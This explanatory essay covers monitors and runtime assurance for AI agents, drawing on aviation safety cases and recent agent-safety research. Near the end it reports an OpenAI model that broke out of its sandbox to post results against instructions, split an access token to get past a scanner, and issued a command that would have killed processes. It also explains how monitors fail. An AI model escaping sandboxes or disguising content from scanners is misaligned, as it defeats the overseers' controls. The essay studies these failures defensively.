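If reviewers tire, sending them more actions can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 50, a reviewer who saw all 125 actions let 39% of the dangerous ones through. When the guard sent only the riskiest 72% of actions, the guard and reviewer together let 22% through. The best share to review is below 100% because the simulation assumes that reliability declines with each extra review, and nobody has yet fitted such a curve to real reviewers of agents. Anthropic's experiment suggests that real people may start far below perfect reliability.

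Software can examine alarms first to save people's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. A fast filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower check reconsiders only what the filter has blocked. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so they are imprecise.

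Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would catch about 9 of them and wrongly block 849 safe actions. Both stages together would catch about 8 and wrongly block 40. A team that could lose at most an afternoon's work would prefer to use both stages. If a single miss could destroy the only copy of a database, catching one more dangerous action might be worth 809 more false alarms, provided that somebody still read them. In Anthropic's design, most false alarms never reach a person, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. The system asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

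The requests that reach people need to include the facts the decision depends on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action. Before the PocketOS deletion, such a request would have named the production database and shown that the newest copy outside the volume was three months old, facts that the `volumeDelete` command did not contain.

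## Connecting the warning to a safe response

Some failures leave too little time for anyone to read an alarm, so software has to respond automatically. A false alarm can then cause an accident rather than just waste someone's attention. Aircraft designers have worked on this problem for decades, and many of their solutions pair a complex controller with a simpler one that takes over in an emergency.

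### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture, which is meant for systems that rely on a component nobody can fully verify, such as a very complex program or a human operator. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one sorts correctly but cannot prove the same of the fast one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in a single pass whether they are in order. If the check fails or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct.

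A flight computer cannot check its commands this way, because it may have no way to tell whether a command is right. Sha's solution is to carry out a command only if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. The Boeing 777, for example, has a new, complex normal controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

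Runtime assurance is the general name for such designs. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four parts besides the machine itself:

| Part | Task | In a car heading for a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Does the job well, without full verification | Cruise control |
| Backup controller | Always has a safe manoeuvre ready | Emergency braking |
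| Monitor | Checks whether the backup could still prevent a failure | Compares the distance with the stopping distance |
| Decision logic | Chooses whose command the machine obeys | A switch |

The standard ASTM F3269 sets out this architecture for unmanned aircraft. It allows several backup controllers, such as one that avoids the ground and one that keeps the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. These can conflict, because a climb away from a hillside may lead into forbidden airspace.

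The monitor can check whether the current state is in a safe set that engineers calculated beforehand by reachability analysis, or it can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. In the simulation, the manoeuvre must avoid failure throughout and end in a safe state. Simulation suits complex systems better, but its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. With simulation, even the backup controller need not be fully reliable, because if it fails to find a new safe path, the system can follow the last one that passed the check.

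Most of these checks concern immediate physical dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the idea to longer plans by checking whether a command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

### One switching cycle

The car from the earlier example travels at 20 m/s and needs 25 m to stop once its brakes engage. Suppose its monitor runs ten times a second. Each distance reading is 0.05 seconds old when it arrives, the calculation takes another 0.05 seconds, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage. If the monitor leaves cruise control on, its next check comes 0.1 seconds later. These delays total half a second, in which the car travels 10 m, so the monitor must switch to braking as soon as a reading falls below 35 m.

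1. A reading of 35.5 m arrives. The backup could still stop the car after one more cycle, so cruise control stays in charge.
2. The next reading is 33.5 m. Another cycle would be too late, so the decision logic switches to emergency braking.
3. By the time it switches, the car is 31.5 m from the wall. When the brakes take hold, it is 25.5 m away.
4. The car stops half a metre from the wall.

If the switch had happened one cycle later, the car would have needed 1.5 m more room than it had. A real design would add a buffer for wet roads and inaccurate sensors.

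The designer also has to decide when to return control to the primary controller. If control returns as soon as the danger has passed, cruise control may repeatedly accelerate and trigger the brakes again. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a complete stop or a person's approval.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft, but the student could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb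 less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over when that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to level wings followed by a 5 g pull-up. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training.

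The system waits until the last moment because an earlier recovery would interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the pilots' ratings that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At the average speed of the student's descent, an aircraft descends at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

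Auto GCAS's developers ranked its requirements, from most to least important, as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". The system therefore does not activate during landing or mid-air refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety buffer or switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off for good, which would leave them with no protection.

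Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the tests ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Around 2016, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service.

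These totals leave out how often the system failed to prevent a crash and how often it took over unnecessarily. A study behind the earlier decision to halt the programme had a similar gap. Shapiro writes that Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, reviewed the study and found that it counted accidents but not hours flown. When he added the hours, the case for installing the system became clear.

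### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic response can be dangerous when it acts on a faulty reading, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Both airliners had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

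Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee investigated the first crash, Lion Air Flight 610, and published its final report in 2019. The left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The pilots should have seen an alert that the two sensors disagreed, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly. The second crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also followed false readings from one sensor.

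Boeing had relied on the pilots to correct such an error. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended MCAS activation left out the other alarms a faulty sensor sets off. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee describes an earlier simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The pilots were the backup controller, but nobody had shown that they could recover from every state MCAS might leave the aircraft in.

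The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and switches itself off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The rule for setting alarm thresholds accounts for the harm an intervention can do. That harm is usually an interruption, but for the original MCAS it included the possible loss of the aircraft.

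### When stopping is not safe

Engineers distinguish three ways in which a system can behave after a fault:

| Behaviour | After a fault, the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Goes to a safe state, usually by stopping | A lift whose brakes close when the power fails |
| Graceful degradation | Continues with reduced service | A shop website that takes orders but no longer shows recommendations |
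| Fail-operational | Continues its full task | An aircraft that flies on with a second flight computer |

The redesigned MCAS is fail-safe, because the aircraft can fly without it. A circuit breaker that rejects requests to one overloaded server lets the rest of a service degrade gracefully.

The suitable behaviour depends on whether the system can reach a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car can stop but an aeroplane in flight cannot, so the aeroplane's safe state might be circling at a safe height. A spacecraft might need a safe orbit. For the same reason, Pandya and colleagues trained their guardrail to recover.

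Software can also be unsafe to stop. Suppose an AI agent updates a firewall by deleting the old rules and then loading new ones. If a monitor pauses it between the two steps, the company's network stays open to attackers until someone notices. One remedy, based on the Simplex rule, is to let the agent delete the old rules only if a tested script can restore them. The monitor then runs this script when it stops the agent. Even a harmless stop can leave work unfinished, as it did with the household tasks that ProbGuard halted.

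### Treating silence as an alarm

A crashed program cannot report its own crash, so a watchdog timer runs a countdown that the program must keep resetting. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog restarts the program or switches to a backup. Across a network, machines send regular signals called heartbeats, and a monitor raises an alarm when a machine's heartbeats stop.

The monitor has to wait long enough to tolerate lost messages. Suppose a machine sends one heartbeat a second and the network loses 1% of them at random. If the monitor raised an alarm after a single missing heartbeat, it would raise a false one about every 100 seconds. Waiting for three missing in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 12 days, but the monitor would then take two to three seconds to notice a real crash. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the three-heartbeat rule would produce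 false alarms more often than that.

For irreversible actions, it helps to reverse the direction of the heartbeat. The monitor sends the agent a permission that expires after ten seconds and renews it as long as everything looks normal. If the monitor crashes, the agent loses within ten seconds the ability to delete or publish anything. The drawback is that every monitor failure interrupts the agent's work.

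Heartbeats miss gray failures, and an agent can send them perfectly while it deletes the wrong database.

### How monitors fail

Monitors often fail because they share something with the system they watch. A monitor that runs on the same machine and under the same user account as an agent stops if the agent kills every process it is allowed to kill. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian nuclear regulation goes further and requires safety systems in nuclear power plants to be completely separate from the control systems.

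Stale data are harder to notice because an old reading can look normal. If the distance reading in the switching example were half a second older than the monitor assumed, the car would be 10 m closer to the wall than it appeared. A monitor should check the time of each reading as well as its value. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate failure monitor that checks for stale signals, missing heartbeats and implausible values, and prevents the backup from acting on them.

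Blocking an automatic takeover also removes the protection it provides. If Auto GCAS cannot determine where the ground is, doing nothing is safer than a random manoeuvre because a pilot is usually still flying. An autonomous agent may have no one ready to take over, so when its monitor loses data, the safer default is to withhold permission for irreversible actions.

### Redundancy and voting

A system with two sensors can detect that one is wrong but not which one. A third sensor lets it use the middle value. If the sensors read 4, 5 and 26 degrees, the middle value is 5, while the average is almost 12.

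Voting works well only if the sensors fail independently. If each of three sensors independently fails on 1% of flights, at least two fail together on about 0.03% of flights. If ice also disables all three on 0.1% of flights, the total rises to 0.13%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. The Boeing 777 guards against a shared processor fault by using three control channels, each with three different makes of processor (*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Purdue University lecture slides on Sha's article).

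Monitors can also vote on alarms. The table shows three independent monitors that each miss 10% of failures and raise a false alarm in 5% of safe runs.

| Monitors needed for an alarm | Missed failures | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

If a failure is irreversible and the response is a short pause, one vote may be enough to trigger the pause. If the response can itself cause an accident, requiring two votes is better. Three copies of the same language model would not achieve these figures, because they would tend to misread the same traces.

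### Graded responses for AI agents

An agent's monitor has more options than letting it run or shutting it down.

| Response | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Warn the user | Everything |
| Require approval for outside actions | Read, calculate and edit private copies |
| Withdraw permission to write | Read |
| Pause the session | Nothing until someone resumes it |
| Suspend the model | Nothing in any session |

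The choice of response should depend on the time left before the failure as well as its probability. If an agent has a 30% chance of leaking a file but is ten steps from sending anything, a warning is enough because the user has time to look at the trace. A 5% chance that the agent's next command will delete the only copy of a database justifies holding the command immediately.

The response also has to take effect in time. Some access tokens remain valid until they expire, even after an operator closes the account. If such a token lasts an hour, withdrawing the agent's permissions does nothing for up to an hour, so the operator has to block the agent's connection instead.

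### Incident response inside the agent's loop

Most safeguards for agents try to prevent incidents. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, add a procedure for when prevention fails. After each step, their system checks whether the agent has just caused an incident. Developers write the rules in plain language. One example works like this:

1. The agent runs some code, which triggers the rule.
2. The agent checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder.
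3. If it has, it deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed and ends the task.
4. It then writes a new rule that blocks plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

The last step is meant to stop the same incident from happening again. A rule this broad could also block harmless copying.

The researchers tested AIR on GPT-5-based agents that wrote code, controlled a simulated household robot or used a web browser. People judged whether each incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. The totals below add up the published results for each type of risk.

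| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Average time to check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 considered repairable | 17 s |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 31 s |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 38 s |

The first row shows the limit of responding after the event. Xiao and colleagues considered repair inapplicable to 445 of the code agent's 567 incidents (78%), classing them as irreversible. The paper uses that word loosely, since these incidents include faulty code that a programmer could correct. But they also include 25 cases in which the agent posted sensitive files online and 8 in which it deleted them. In those cases AIR can only prevent a repetition, which is little help to a company that has lost its only database.

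AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. Even with none in 50 tasks, the true rate could be almost 6%, and the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, so many runs may have tested few of the rules. The researchers report no false-alarm test for the code agent. Checking made safe tasks about 40% slower.

In AIR, the agent itself judges whether an incident has occurred and carries out the repair, so the same error can both cause an incident and keep AIR from detecting it. For example, an agent that misunderstands which files are sensitive may copy one and then fail to recognise the mistake. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a separate check. They also had a language model write the rules, and some of the repairs it proposed were impossible, such as "restore deleted file".

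### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a response that applied to a whole model. The company had given some staff access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

In one test, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the public benchmark's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The publication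 could not be undone, although the harm in this case seems small.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, neither of which would look wrong if checked alone, and rejoined them when the code ran.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. The company built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and gave users a better view of its actions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The user then decides whether to continue, so the safeguard depends on the user examining those actions instead of approving by habit.

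To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity. It then restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

The account omits details needed to judge the monitor: the number of situations replayed, the detection rate before and after the change, how early the monitor intervened, and the dates of the pause. The replay also cannot show the false alarm rate, because it used only situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat the same action each time, so if the set was small, chance could explain part of the improvement. The company has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt less often, but without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether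 it now misses more misbehavior.

One of the "low-severity" misses should also count as serious for a monitor of irreversible failures. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop in its part of the computing cluster. The command did no damage only because it happened to time out before it ran.

### Warning levels for organisations

Session monitors cannot show whether similar incidents are becoming more common across companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes tracking this with indications and warning, a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate threats. Analysts list in advance the behaviour that would point to a threat, then record each documented case of it.

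The institute defines loss of control as a state in which operators can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. That lies past the point of no return, so the warning has to come earlier. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The evidence determines a warning level:

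| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree on one indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised and corrections ineffective |

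The levels leave room for disagreement. An analyst could rate OpenAI's split-token incident at level 2 because it was isolated, or at level 4 because the model hid the token from a scanner. But the model told the user what it was doing, so it is debatable whether this was "strategic concealment". The definitions also count incidents without accounting for the number of sessions. Ten incidents in a thousand sessions would be far more worrying than ten in a hundred million, and a growing number of users could raise the level even if the models were becoming safer.

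Nobody can yet measure how well the indicators predict loss of control, including their recall and lead time, because there is no confirmed case. The institute reports that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments or real use, but it calls loss of control hypothetical. For now, the method is useful for getting engineers and managers to agree on responses in advance. For example, a company could decide that at level 3 it would withdraw its agents' access to production systems, and name the person who must do it.
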